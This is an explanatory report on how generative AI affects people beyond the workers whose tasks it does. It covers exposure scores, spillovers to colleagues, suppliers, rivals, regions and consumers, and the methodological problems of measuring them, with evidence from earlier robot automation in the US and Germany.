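# Indirect effects of generative AI on suppliers, co-workers, regions and consumers

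## How can AI affect people whose own work it does not do?

Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that produces text, computer code, images and other material on request. Firms use it for part of the work of programmers, clerks, translators, customer-service agents and others. Its direct effect is the change in jobs or pay among workers whose own tasks it can do. It also affects other people, such as the colleague who checks a clerk's figures, the freelancer who used to take the overflow work, the owner of the café where the clerk bought lunch, and the client who pays the bill. These indirect effects, or spillovers, can be gains or losses.

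Most research so far concerns AI's direct effect on people whose work it does. According to a review from Brookings, a Washington think tank, researchers usually rank occupations by how likely AI is to affect them, then compare employment trends at the top and bottom of the ranking. The results depend on the ranking, so this section explains it first.

### What AI exposure measures

AI exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up. Most studies use scores derived from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). For that paper, human annotators and GPT-4 sorted the tasks in O\*NET, a US government database covering about a thousand occupations, into three classes. A task is E1, and scores 1, if a chatbot alone could cut the time it takes by at least half without loss of quality. It is E2, and scores 0.5, if the same saving would need further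 software built on top of the model. All other tasks are E0 and score 0. An occupation's exposure, written β, is the average score of its tasks, with core tasks counting double. A stricter version, α, scores E2 tasks as 0, and a looser one, ζ, scores them as 1.

A clerk in a hypothetical accounting firm divides the week equally among four core tasks: drafting letters to clients (E1), coding invoices (E2), reconciling accounts (E2) and collecting documents in person (E0). The clerk's exposure is 0.25 on α, 0.5 on β and 0.75 on ζ, but these scores don't measure the share of clerks who will lose their jobs. If AI exactly halves the time for drafting and the firm buys no additional software, each clerk saves an eighth of the week. If the firm also buys software that halves the time for coding invoices and reconciling accounts, each clerk saves three-eighths. Work that occupied ten clerks would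 then need between 6.25 and 8.75, but only if the firm adopts the tools, spends no time checking the output and has no new work to fill the freed hours.

Eloundou and colleagues stated that their measure does not distinguish AI that helps a worker from AI that replaces one. Using β, which gives E2 tasks half credit, they estimated that 19% of US workers are in occupations with more than half of their tasks exposed, and 80% are in occupations with at least a tenth exposed. The number of workers who count as exposed depends heavily on that half credit. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) used the 2023 ratings to recompute how many US workers are in occupations that score above 0.5. They found 5.5 million if E2 tasks get no credit, 36.2 million at half credit and 74.1 million at full credit. No data can settle which weight is right, because the choice depends on how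 much to count software that nobody has built yet.

Exposure scores also depend on which AI model assigns them. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave three leading models the same rubric and tasks, and mean exposure differed 3.6-fold between them. When they used the scores to estimate effects on US counties, the results ranged from a significant loss to an insignificant gain, depending on the model.

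People use AI for far fewer work tasks than it could feasibly do. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, compared the tasks rated feasible for AI with those for which people used Claude at work. In computer and mathematical occupations, 94% of tasks were rated feasible and Claude covered 33%. The true gap is smaller because Anthropic's logs exclude work done with other products, but some of it comes from legal constraints, missing software and the need for a human to verify the result. AI use also does not amount to job loss. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) points out that usage data do not show how an employer's demand for labour changes once a task becomes cheaper. Anthropic also cites an earlier attempt to rank vulnerable jobs, which identified about a quarter of US jobs as ones that could move abroad. A decade later, most of those jobs still had healthy employment growth.

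### Six channels out of one firm

Suppose the accounting firm employed ten clerks at $50,000 a year each and now does the same work with eight, which cuts its wage bill by $100,000. It spends $20,000 of that on the AI tool, gives up $50,000 by lowering the annual fee for each of its 400 clients from $2,500 to $2,375, and keeps the other $30,000 as profit. The two clerks' former pay now goes to the AI vendor, the clients and the owner. These figures are made up, but in any real case the money saved on wages also has to go to somebody.

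The nearest people affected are colleagues inside the firm, where senior and junior staff may fare differently. Four accountants review and sign what the clerks prepare. If lower fees bring in 20 new clients, the work grows by 5%, and the firm needs 5% more of the accountants' time. The accountants are complementary workers, meaning that their labour becomes more valuable when another input, in this case the clerks' part of the job, becomes cheaper. The clerks gain much less from the same growth. The firm now needs 8.4 of them, and the workload would have to rise by 25% before the firm needed ten again. The accountants lose, however, if the tool also drafts the review or if the firm hands them the tasks that the two clerks left behind.

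Contractors and other suppliers can similarly gain or lose, depending on whether they sell something that AI replaces or something that the firm's cheaper service uses. The AI vendor has gained $20,000 in sales. A freelance bookkeeper who used to earn $15,000 from the firm every tax season may lose all of it, because a firm with spare capacity often starts by taking back its overflow work, and this loss is not recorded as a layoff. A supplier whose product the firm needs in proportion to its clients, such as a secure document store, sells more if the firm grows.

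If the 20 new clients left a rival across town that charged the same $2,500, the rival has lost $50,000 in fees, a clerk's yearly pay, and may cut a clerk even though it has bought no AI. But the new clients may instead be people who used to do their own books, in which case the market has grown. The rival may also copy the method or hire two experienced clerks who have just become available. Evidence on adopters alone can miss these effects. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of Generative AI on Labor Markets* (2026) cites a study of firms that adopted earlier forms of AI between 2010 and 2023. These firms grew faster than others in their industries, and their net employment rose even in jobs where AI could replace more of the tasks. That growth is good for their staff, but some of it may be business that competitors lost.

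AI can also affect people in the occupations that displaced workers enter. Two clerks losing their jobs make no difference to a regional labour market, but if a hundred firms each lay off two, many of those 200 clerks will apply for jobs that need similar skills, such as receptionist. In a region with 2,000 receptionists, that could increase the supply by up to a tenth. Employers can then offer lower pay, or hire former clerks instead of people who would otherwise have got the jobs. This is a ripple effect, a change that reaches one occupation because workers enter or leave it after a shock to another. del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) conclude in *AI and jobs* that an occupation closely linked to highly exposed ones may be more exposed in practice than a score based on its own tasks suggests. Ripple effects can also benefit workers. If AI makes accounting so cheap that firms expand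 and hire receptionists into other jobs, the remaining receptionists become scarcer and can ask for higher pay.

Local spending depends on how quickly the clerks find work. If the clerks, the clients and the owner all live in the same town and spend half of any extra dollar there, local shops lose $50,000 in sales while the two clerks have no income. The shops gain $25,000 from the clients' savings and $15,000 from the owner's profit, which leaves them $10,000 down, or $25,000 down if the owner lives elsewhere. The lost sales are a demand externality, a cost of the layoffs that falls on other firms and that the accounting firm has no reason to consider. If both clerks instead find jobs at $40,000 that would otherwise have stood empty, the sales lost from their lower pay shrink to $10,000, and the shops end up $30,000 ahead, or $15,000 ahead if the owner lives elsewhere. According to Brookings,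 office and clerical work is not especially concentrated in particular local labour markets, so people who lose such jobs may find plenty of others nearby. But the Congressional Research Service notes that new jobs may arise in other industries or other places, and for other people.

Finally, the clients save $125 each. This adds to their consumer surplus, which is what a product is worth to its users beyond what they pay for it. They save only because the firm cut its fees, either by choice or because rivals forced it to. A firm without competitors could have kept its fees at $2,500, and the owner would have received the whole gain. Quality also affects the surplus. Clients benefit from faster returns even at the old price, but a single misread invoice that costs one client a $500 penalty cancels the savings of four clients.

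Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that cheaper output can raise employment if customers buy much more of it or spend their savings in other sectors. If the accounting firm cut its fee by 5%, it would need 25% more work, five times the percentage cut in price, to bring back all ten clerks. Demand rarely responds that strongly to price, so any net gain in jobs would more likely come at the other businesses where clients spend the $125 they save.

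### How large is the direct effect?

Indirect effects that begin with lost jobs cannot be large while few people have lost jobs. The most detailed US evidence on the direct effect is the August 2026 update of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). It uses ADP payroll records from a fixed set of firms that together employ between 3.5 and 5 million people, and sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI (β). Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the shortfall was 15%.

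Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment grew by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so there is no sign of economy-wide displacement. The gap among young workers arose because firms hired fewer of them into the most exposed occupations, not because those already there left or lost their jobs at a rising rate. The declines are also steeper where people use Claude mainly to hand over tasks than where they use it as an aid.

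The 19% gap concerns a small share of workers. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of employment in the payroll sample in November 2022, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's dashboard, and about 57% of them worked in the two exposed groups. That is roughly 4.2% of all jobs in the sample. If this 4.2% had grown by 10% instead of shrinking by 11%, total employment would be higher by about 0.9% of its 2022 level, so that is the share of jobs missing if AI caused the entire gap. If each missing job had led to the loss of one more elsewhere, the total would still be under 2% over three and a half years.

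Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and say they do not estimate a causal effect of AI. Exposed occupations had grown rapidly during the pandemic and were already declining before ChatGPT, but by late 2022 they were only back at their earlier position, and they have kept falling since. Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. In a regression comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed, the gap for young workers is 18 percentage points, but it halves to 9 after adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation. Nobody can yet tell whether something else has gone wrong for graduates or AI is best at what people learn from textbooks, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

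The gap is also much wider in the payroll data than in national surveys. From 2022 to 2024 it was 13 points in the ADP sample and 2 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The two sources give very similar results for professional, information and financial services, but different results for education, health and public administration. Some of the missing jobs may have moved to firms outside the sample. And if young people who could not get exposed jobs took less-exposed ones, the comparison counts them twice, once as a loss and once as a gain. For these reasons, 0.9% is more likely too high than too low for the country as a whole, at least for young workers.

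There are some signs of layoffs in California. The state's tracker of unemployment claims shows increases among highly exposed workers who are well educated or who work in technology or San Francisco, according to Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers*. The tracker's makers also warn that other causes could explain the increases. National figures are inconclusive. *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) reports that US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year before, while employers shed 6,000 jobs over the month. But the labour force had shrunk by a million over the year, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026), and people who stop looking for work do not count as unemployed.

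The small direct effect mainly limits two of the six channels, the crowding of other occupations and the loss of local spending. Both require people to have lost a job or failed to get one. So far these are mostly young people who were never hired, and they will compete for other entry-level work rather than for jobs suited to experienced clerks. Particular towns or occupations could still be affected. The other channels are not limited in this way. If the accounting firm had kept all ten clerks, taken on a quarter more work and cut its fees, nobody there would have lost a job, but the freelancer and the rival across town could still have lost business while the clients saved money.

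## How can indirect effects be measured?

Researchers usually compare workers or places that are more exposed to AI with those that are less exposed. This is a good way to find out which group has fallen behind, but it doesn't reliably measure the total number of jobs gained or lost, because part of AI's effect reaches both groups and cancels out when researchers subtract one group's outcomes from the other's.

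### The missing intercept

Suppose the change in a region's employment rate depends on AI in two ways:

change in employment rate = a + b · (own exposure) + c · (average exposure) + error

Here a is the change that would have happened without AI, and the error is whatever else is specific to the region. The coefficient b measures the effect of a region's own exposure, and c measures the effect of nationwide exposure on every region. The effect c is positive if cheaper services leave customers everywhere with more money to spend, and negative if people who lose their jobs in one region compete for work in the others. When exposure rises by one unit everywhere, employment changes by the aggregate effect, b + c, rather than by the relative effect, b, alone.

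Suppose two regions, East and West, each have 100,000 working-age adults. AI could do 30% of the work in East and 10% in West, so average exposure is 20%. Suppose also that a is zero, and that every ten points of a region's own exposure changes its employment rate by −2 percentage points (b), while every ten points of average exposure changes it by +2.5 (c). East's employment rate falls 6 points because of its own exposure and rises 5 because of average exposure, so 1,000 fewer people there have jobs. West's rate falls 2 points and rises 5, so 3,000 more people there have jobs. Across both regions, 2,000 more people have jobs.

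A researcher who compares them sees that East, with twenty points more exposure, did 4 percentage points worse. This gives b = −2 for every ten points, which is right. But the 5 points that both regions gained have dropped out of the calculation. If the researcher now multiplies −2 by the average exposure to get a national figure, the answer is a loss of 4 points, or 8,000 jobs. The comparison would also look exactly the same if c were −1 and both regions had lost heavily:

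| Change in jobs | East | West | East minus West | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If c = +2.5 | −1,000 | +3,000 | −4,000 | +2,000 |
| If c = −1 | −8,000 | −4,000 | −4,000 | −12,000 |

The economist Benjamin Moll gives the general version in the lecture slides *From Cross-section to Aggregates*. At any one date, average exposure has the same value for every region, so a regression cannot separate its effect from *a*. Both are included in the intercept, the part of the equation that all regions share. The researcher learns the slope, *b*, but not how much of the intercept is due to AI. Economists call this the missing intercept problem. Estimating AI's contribution to the intercept requires a model of how regions affect one another, and Moll guesses that there is "no general solution".

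The best-known dispute over the problem concerns Chinese imports. Autor, Dorn and Hanson compared US regions whose factories competed with Chinese goods with regions whose factories did not. They multiplied the regional effect by the national growth in imports and estimated that about 1.5 million manufacturing jobs were lost between 1990 and 2007. They offered this as a benchmark and acknowledged that it left out effects common to all regions. *The Invisible Hand Screws Up Your Regression* (Albrecht, 2025) discusses two models that try to include those effects, both compatible with the regional comparison. In one, imports eliminate 2.2 million jobs, because a shrinking factory town also makes nearby firms less productive. In the other, imports add 1.5 million jobs, because the model allows people throughout the country to change how much they work.

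### When spillovers distort the comparison itself

In the example of East and West, the indirect effect is equally large in both regions, so b is still correct. If the effect is uneven, b is wrong too. Suppose there are 1,000 clerks and 1,000 receptionists. AI removes 100 clerks' jobs, and 60 of those clerks become receptionists in posts that would otherwise have stayed empty. Employment falls by 10% among clerks and rises by 6% among receptionists, a gap of 16 points. The true loss is 10% of clerks' jobs, or 2% of jobs in the two occupations together. For pay, the comparison can instead understate the loss. If clerks' pay falls by 5% and the newcomers push receptionists' pay down by 4%, the gap is only 1 point.

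The estimate can even have the wrong sign. *A Market Interpretation of Treatment Effects* (Minton and Mulligan, 2024) shows this for an industry in which some firms become more productive. Suppose half of a city's accounting firms adopt a tool that lets each handle 20% more work, so the total supply of accounting grows by 10%. If fees must fall by 2% to sell each extra 1%, they fall by 20%. An adopter then does 1.2 times as much work at 0.8 of the old fee and earns 96% of its former revenue, while a firm without the tool earns 80%. Comparing the two gives an estimated gain of 16 percentage points, although the adopters' revenue has fallen by 4%. If every firm adopts the tool, fees fall by 40% and each firm earns 72% of its former revenue.

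A smaller trial doesn't solve this. If only 1% of the firms get the tool, fees fall by just 0.4%, the adopters' revenue rises by 19.5%, and the other firms are hardly affected. The estimate is then almost exactly right for those few adopters, but revenue would still fall by 28% if every firm adopted the tool. Albrecht compares this to a concert, where one person who stands up sees better than the person behind, but nobody gains if everyone stands.

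Studies of AI tools face the same limit. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) examines a cover-letter tool that an online job platform offered its users. It splits the difference between workers with and without the tool into two parts: the tool's effect on a worker in a market where AI is already in use, and any difference in how the market-wide change affected the two groups. If the change affected both groups equally, the second part is zero and the comparison correctly measures the advantage of having the tool, but not AI's effect on all applicants together.

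### Predicting exposure from local industries

Few statistics record how much AI the firms in a given town use, but researchers who want to compare places can predict it with a shift-share design. They take each industry's share of local employment at an early date, multiply it by the national rise in AI use in that industry, and add up the results. Suppose 10% of a town's jobs were in data processing, where the share of firms using AI rose by 6 points, and the other 90% were in industries where it rose by 1 point. The town's predicted exposure is 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5 points. If all its jobs were in those other industries, its predicted exposure would be 1 point. The researchers then test whether employment changed differently in towns with higher predicted exposure, after adjusting for other differences such as age and education.

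Predicting a town's AI use from its early industry shares and national trends can be more useful than measuring it directly. Firms that are doing well may both hire people and buy AI, so in data on actual use, AI could appear to create jobs even if it had no effect. The prediction depends much less on how well the town's own firms are doing. But the method still assumes that towns would have followed similar paths without AI, or at least that nothing else systematically helped or hurt the industries that adopted it.

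It is hard to separate the effects of AI from those of other changes in the same places. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) uses a shift-share design, which combines each neighbourhood's mix of industries in 2018 with the national growth of AI-related jobs. Wages stagnated in the more exposed neighbourhoods. Over the same years, however, the government tightened antitrust rules for technology firms, the pandemic began and subsided, and the property market slumped. Any of these could have held down wages in the same neighbourhoods. The estimate for 2024, when generative AI was most widely used, is still negative but not statistically distinguishable from zero.

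### One local loss, two possible national effects

*The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Huang, 2025) is the fullest attempt to estimate AI's national effect from its local effects. Huang, an economist at the International Monetary Fund, studied 722 US commuting zones between 2010 and 2021, so the data end before ChatGPT's release. AI here means machine learning, machine vision, language processing, voice recognition and self-driving vehicles in warehouses and factories.

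Huang predicted each zone's exposure from its industries in 2010 and the share of US firms in each industry that had adopted these technologies by 2021. Because a boom in a US industry could have driven both adoption and hiring, Huang used only the part of this exposure that could also be predicted from the zone's industries in 1990 and AI adoption in the European Union. This method follows Acemoglu and Restrepo's study of industrial robots. Huang also adjusted for zones' exposure to robots and Chinese imports.

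In a zone with one standard deviation more exposure, the employment rate fell by 0.976 percentage points more over the period (95% confidence interval about 0.2 to 1.8). Pay fell by 2.3% more, though this estimate is less certain. The losses were mainly in manufacturing and low-skill services such as shops and transport, and among people who had finished high school but had no degree. Graduates' employment barely changed, even though their occupations are usually rated as more exposed to AI.

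These figures already include some indirect effects. If an office lays off clerks and the café next door then lets a waiter go, both job losses count toward the same zone's total, and the design cannot separate them. It also misses any effect that AI had equally on all 722 zones.

To estimate that common part, Huang built a general-equilibrium model in which zones trade with one another, firms adopt AI if the savings justify an upfront cost, and households spend their wages and their share of profits. Huang chose the model's parameters so that it reproduces the measured local losses exactly. In the model, one additional adopter per thousand firms changes the national employment rate by between −0.20 and +0.15 percentage points. The comparison between zones gives −0.75 points per additional adopter, when converted using a standard deviation of exposure of about 1.3 adopters per thousand firms.

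Whether national employment rises or falls depends on how much cheaper AI is than the labour it replaces. If the accounting firm's tool cost $95,000 a year instead of $20,000, the firm would still save money by replacing two clerks who earn $50,000 each. But it would have only $5,000 left for lower fees and higher profits, which would add little new spending to create jobs elsewhere. In Huang's main version, AI saves 27% of the cost and national employment rises by 0.14 points, but with much smaller savings employment falls.

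The 27% is the average from two experiments in which generative AI sped up writing by 40% and customer service by 15%. Huang considers it optimistic, and the adoption data cover an older technology. A national loss is therefore quite possible from the AI that firms were using before 2022. Generative AI could produce a national gain under the model, but Huang had no data on its local effects to fit the model to.

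The exact sizes are not very reliable. In the model, that one additional adopter per thousand raises national output by 2.3% to 5.5%. If a tenth of all firms adopted, multiplying this effect by a hundred would imply that output more than triples. This is partly because the adoption measure averages five technologies, so one "adopter" can represent up to five firms that each use one of them. The local estimate may also include the effects of other problems in places with similar industries. Huang tested for this by checking whether later AI exposure was related to employment changes between 1980 and 2010, and found no significant relationship. But the margin of error is wide enough to include an earlier decline nearly as large as the later one.

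### Matching the method to the channel

Other methods recover more of the indirect effects, though each suits only some of the people whom AI affects.

| Method | Whom it can cover | What it assumes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift-share comparison of places | Everyone in an area, mixed together | Areas with different industries would otherwise have fared alike | Effects common to all areas |
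| Trial that varies the share treated | Rivals and competing job seekers | Little spills over from one area to the next | National effects |
| Regression with linked exposure | Suppliers, rivals, neighbouring places, related occupations | The researcher has picked the right links | Effects that travel by other routes |
| Linked employer-employee records | Colleagues, and workers in jobs that displaced people enter | Similar but unaffected workers exist for comparison | Customers and most freelancers |
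| Input-output table | Suppliers and their own suppliers | Industries keep buying in the same proportions | Price changes and new kinds of supplier |
| General-equilibrium model | Anyone the researcher includes | The equations and their values are right | Whatever the equations omit |
| Choice experiment | Customers | Choices reveal what a product is worth | Workers and non-users |

**Trials across whole labour markets.** The clearest evidence that a comparison group can lose out comes from a French trial of job counselling, reported in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2013). Private agencies offered intensive help to graduates under 30 who had been looking for work for at least six months. The researchers sorted 235 local labour markets into groups of five similar ones. Within each group, they randomly assigned the share of eligible job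 seekers the agencies would approach in each market: none, 25%, 50%, 75% or all. They then randomly chose which individuals to approach. This left two groups without the offer, job seekers in markets where others received it and job seekers in markets where nobody did.

Among those without a job at the start, people who received the offer were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job eight months later than people in the same area who did not receive it. Researchers running an ordinary trial would have reported this difference as the programme's effect. But the people who did not receive the offer were 2.1 points less likely to have such a job than people in areas without the programme. Most of the apparent gain came from this loss, and the remaining 0.4 points are indistinguishable from zero. In areas of high unemployment after the 2008 recession began, the loss was 7.7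 points. Within a year of the offer, the advantage of receiving it had disappeared.

Even this large trial had limited statistical power. The 2.1-point loss is significant only at the 10% level. Crépon and colleagues point out that the eligible graduates made up 19% of young job seekers, so raising the share treated from 25% to 75% changed the treatment of less than a tenth of the people competing for jobs. Only 35% of those who received the offer enrolled. The researchers could not show that the losses grew with the share treated, and they had no data on the older or less educated people who may also have been harmed. They also had to assume that few people crossed between areas, which is plausible in France, where only 17% of comparable job finders had moved for the job.

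A similar trial of AI would give a tool to some of the firms in each of a few hundred towns, vary the share from town to town, and track staff and sales at the firms that did not receive it. The trial would be expensive, and the firms left out could buy a similar tool.

Where a trial is impossible, researchers can add the AI exposure of neighbours, customers or rivals to the ordinary comparison as a separate term. In a study of accounting firms, for example, the regression would include both each firm's own use of AI and its competitors' use.

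The results depend heavily on which links the researcher includes, as studies of Chinese imports show. *Heterogeneous Effects of Endogenous Treatments with Interference and Spillovers* (2025) finds that 84% of US commuting zones have at least one neighbour hit by the imports, and that a zone's own losses are larger when it has one. Adão, Arkolakis and Esposito's *General Equilibrium Effects in Space* also finds that damage elsewhere adds to a zone's own, and that total losses are well above earlier estimates. But Ugolini (2026), who traced trade between zones by road, rail, water and air, finds that spillovers reduce the estimated fall in manufacturing employment by about 60%. When imports put some American producers out of business, part of their trade went to producers in less affected regions.

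These findings may describe different links. A town suffers when a nearby factory closes but can gain when a distant competitor closes. A regression that includes only one kind of link gives a skewed estimate of the total effect. It also misses effects that reach everyone, such as a cut in interest rates after a wave of layoffs.

Linked employer-employee records follow people from one employer to the next. They could show that a displaced clerk became a receptionist and how existing receptionists' pay then changed. These records seldom show which employers use AI, so researchers need to link them to a survey. The records also contain little about freelancers. Brookings warns of a "streetlamp bias" in early research on AI, a tendency to study whatever the available data cover.

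**Tracing purchases.** An input-output table records how much each industry buys from every other per dollar of its own sales. Suppose accountants spend 10 cents of every dollar on couriers, and couriers spend 5 cents on accountants. If accountants receive $1 million in new orders, they spend $100,000 on couriers, who spend $5,000 of that on accountants, who spend another $500 on couriers, and so on. For a whole economy, the resulting total sales in each industry are (I − A)⁻¹f, where f lists the new orders in each industry, A holds the spending per dollar, and I is the identity matrix.

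The calculation keeps the proportions in A fixed, but AI is likely to change them. If an accounting firm replaces its freelance bookkeeper with a software subscription, a table from a few years earlier assigns that spending to the wrong supplier. The method works better for a firm that grows without changing what it buys.

**Modelling the whole economy.** A general-equilibrium model can in principle include every channel, but its answer can depend heavily on a single assumption, as Huang's results show. A model may also fit the data badly. Adão and colleagues found that existing models of Chinese import competition implied much smaller differences between US regions than Autor, Dorn and Hanson had measured. Fitting a model to measured regional differences, as Huang did for AI, removes the mismatch but doesn't test what the model implies about the effect common to all regions.

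Evidence from past events can sometimes replace part of the model. Wolf (2020), in *The Missing Intercept*, works out when extra household spending affects the economy in the same way as extra government spending. Under those conditions, data on past government spending can supply the missing intercept for a policy such as tax rebates. *Estimating the Missing Intercept*, a Federal Reserve working paper, combines regional differences and national changes over time in one statistical model, and applies it to government spending and stock market gains. Neither approach transfers easily to generative AI, which has arrived only once and so lacks the record of repeated changes that exists for government spending.

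Choice experiments can measure consumer surplus, which is how much more users would have been willing to pay for a service than they did. Prices don't show this, and many AI services are free. Researchers offer people money to go without a service for, say, a month, and vary the amount at random. If half of those offered $30 refuse, about half of users value a month of the service at more than $30. The responses to different amounts give the demand curve, and subtracting what people already pay gives the consumer surplus. Participants have a reason to answer honestly if the researchers carry out some of the choices for real. Economists have valued chatbots this way.

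Each participant, however, gives up the service while everyone else keeps it. A job seeker might ask for $50 to give up a cover-letter tool only because rival applicants have one. If all applicants lost the tool, they might be no worse off, so adding up their individual answers would overstate its value to them as a group.

### How much job loss could the data have missed?

Several comparisons based on US survey data have found no clear fall in employment in occupations exposed to generative AI. Either AI has eliminated few jobs, or the data are too noisy to show the loss. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) calculates how large a loss these comparisons could have missed.

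In one benchmark scenario, employers turn all the time AI saves into job cuts. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, US workers spent 4.1% to 6.3% of their hours using generative AI. They reported that it saved them 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours, or roughly 36 minutes for every 100 minutes of use. In this scenario, an occupation that spends a tenth of its time using AI would therefore lose about 3.6% of its jobs.

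Meng and Chen then repeated the Budget Lab at Yale's comparison between more and less exposed occupations. Employment grew by 1.3% more in the exposed group, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.0% less to 7.6% more. The lower end corresponds to a loss of 0.39 for each unit of time spent using AI, which is above the benchmark of 0.36. The comparison could therefore have produced this result even if employers had converted every saved hour into job cuts. A second comparison, based on work by the economist Bharat Chandar, is consistent with a loss of up to 0.45, against a benchmark of 0.35.

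The Budget Lab result is borderline. One version, which removes the trend from 2015 to 2019, at first seemed to rule out the benchmark. When Meng and Chen increased the number of random draws in their simulation from 499 to almost two million, the upper limit was 0.38, which no longer ruled out the benchmark.

The null results are therefore compatible with the gap among young workers in the payroll data, which equals about 0.9% of all jobs. If employers turned all the saved time into job cuts, in proportion to the hours saved, the loss would be larger, at about 1.4% to 2.2% of jobs.

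Meng and Chen had to assume that an hour of AI use has the same effect on employment in every occupation, and that the exposure scores predict how many hours people use it. They could not confirm either assumption. They also assumed that there are no spillovers related to exposure. If displaced workers move into less exposed occupations, the true upper limit is lower. If AI instead reduces hiring by the same amount in every occupation, even a precise comparison would not detect the reduction.

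More data would reduce the noise. In a separate comparison of 686 occupations, the standard error would have to be 51% to 64% smaller for a result like the present one to rule out the benchmark. Standard errors usually shrink with the square root of the sample size, so this would take about four to eight times as many independent observations, which is more than the number of occupations that exist. Wider use of AI would make a loss easier to detect. So would data on how many hours each occupation spends using AI, which Meng and Chen ask the organisations that track AI and jobs to publish.

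Indirect effects are harder still to detect, because they are often smaller and spread over more people. Suppose an exposed occupation loses 3.6% of its jobs, and half of the people affected look for work in an occupation five times as large. They would increase the labour supply there by 0.36%. The Budget Lab comparison, as Meng and Chen repeated it, has a margin of error of about six percentage points in either direction.

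## What did earlier automation do to local workers outside the automated jobs?

Industrial robots, office computers and mechanical telephone exchanges took over work people used to do. They arrived long enough ago for researchers to see what happened to other local people, such as shop assistants in factory towns and young women who might have become telephone operators. Some of these people lost heavily and others gained.

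### Robots in American factory regions

An industrial robot is a machine that can do several manual tasks, such as welding, painting and packing, without a human operator. US firms added about 120,000 of them between 1993 and 2007, roughly one for every thousand workers. In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) compared 722 US commuting zones between 1990 and 2007. They used a shift-share design to predict each zone's robots from its industries, counting only the part of US adoption that they could predict from adoption in the same industries in five European countries. Huang later used European adoption in the same way to study AI.

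Their estimates for one more robot per thousand workers are:

| | Employment rate | Hourly pay | Jobs lost per robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the zone with the robot, relative to other zones | −0.39 points | −0.77% | about 6 |
| In the whole country, according to a model | −0.20 points | −0.42% | 3.3 |

The local estimate implies 756,000 lost jobs when applied to all 120,000 robots, and the national estimate implies about 400,000. The national figure is lower because it includes benefits that spread across zones, which a comparison between zones cancels out. For example, robots in Detroit make cars cheaper for buyers in Omaha, and some of the profits go to shareholders in other states. The size of these benefits depends on assumptions, including that a robot cuts the cost of a task by 30%. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore advise more caution about the national figures than about the local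 ones.

Most of the local job losses were outside manufacturing. In one version of the comparison, a zone's employment rate fell by 0.45 percentage points for each additional robot per thousand workers, and manufacturing accounted for 0.16 of those points. The rest came from businesses that sell mainly to local people, including builders, shops and personal services. If the six jobs lost per robot divide in the same way, about two were in manufacturing and four elsewhere.

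Lost spending is the most likely cause of the job losses outside manufacturing. If former factory workers had only competed with shop assistants for work, pay in shops would have fallen but the number of jobs would not. House prices and rents also fell in the exposed zones, which would have reduced work for builders. Men's employment rate fell by 0.57 points and women's by 0.34. The men's losses were concentrated in manufacturing, while the women's were mostly outside it.

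No group of local workers clearly gained. Acemoglu and Restrepo found no occupation in which employment grew because of the robots, and no benefit even for people with a master's degree or doctorate. Wage income fell in the exposed zones, and income from other sources, such as profits, did not rise measurably, perhaps because the owners who profited from the robots lived elsewhere. About three-quarters of the additional people without jobs stopped looking for work, and more people claimed disability and retirement benefits.

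The main doubt about these results is that the car industry used 38% of the robots and had other problems in those years. Differences in car employment explain two-thirds of the variation in exposure between zones. But robots in other industries had a similar effect, and employment in the exposed zones had not fallen faster than elsewhere between 1970 and 1990. When the researchers extended the period to 2014, the loss of pay was over 40% larger and the loss of employment was about 40% smaller, perhaps because some jobs came back once wages had fallen.

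### German regions that lost factory jobs and gained others

Germany installed far more robots per worker than the United States, yet its regions exposed to robots did not lose jobs overall. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) applied nearly the same method to 402 German regions between 1994 and 2014, using linked employer-employee records from the social security system. In the average region, the predicted number of robots rose by 4.6 per thousand workers.

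For each robot, a region lost about 1.7 manufacturing jobs and gained about 2.0 jobs in other industries. Neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero once the margin of error accounts for similarities between regions with the same industries. The estimate for total employment is more informative. One more robot per thousand workers raised it by an estimated 0.07%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.3% to +0.4%. The American estimate is a fall of about 1%, well outside that range, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the two countries.

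Manufacturing lost a similar number of jobs per robot in both countries, about two in the United States and 1.7 in Germany. In other industries, American zones lost about four jobs per robot, while German regions gained two.

Nearly all the German job gains were in business services, such as IT, cleaning and security work done for other firms. Restaurants, hotels and hairdressers hardly grew, so the new jobs seem to have come from spending by local firms rather than local households. Some of these jobs may have been outsourced rather than new. If a car plant dismisses its cleaners and hires a cleaning company, manufacturing loses jobs and business services gain them, even though the work is the same. Dauth and colleagues consider it possible that robots sped up this kind of outsourcing, but they did not measure how much of the growth it explains.

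Employment changed little for people who already worked in services, and the small rise in service pay is within the margin of error. Most of the adjustment fell on people who had not yet started work in 1994. Factories with more robots hired fewer of them, and more began their careers in services instead.

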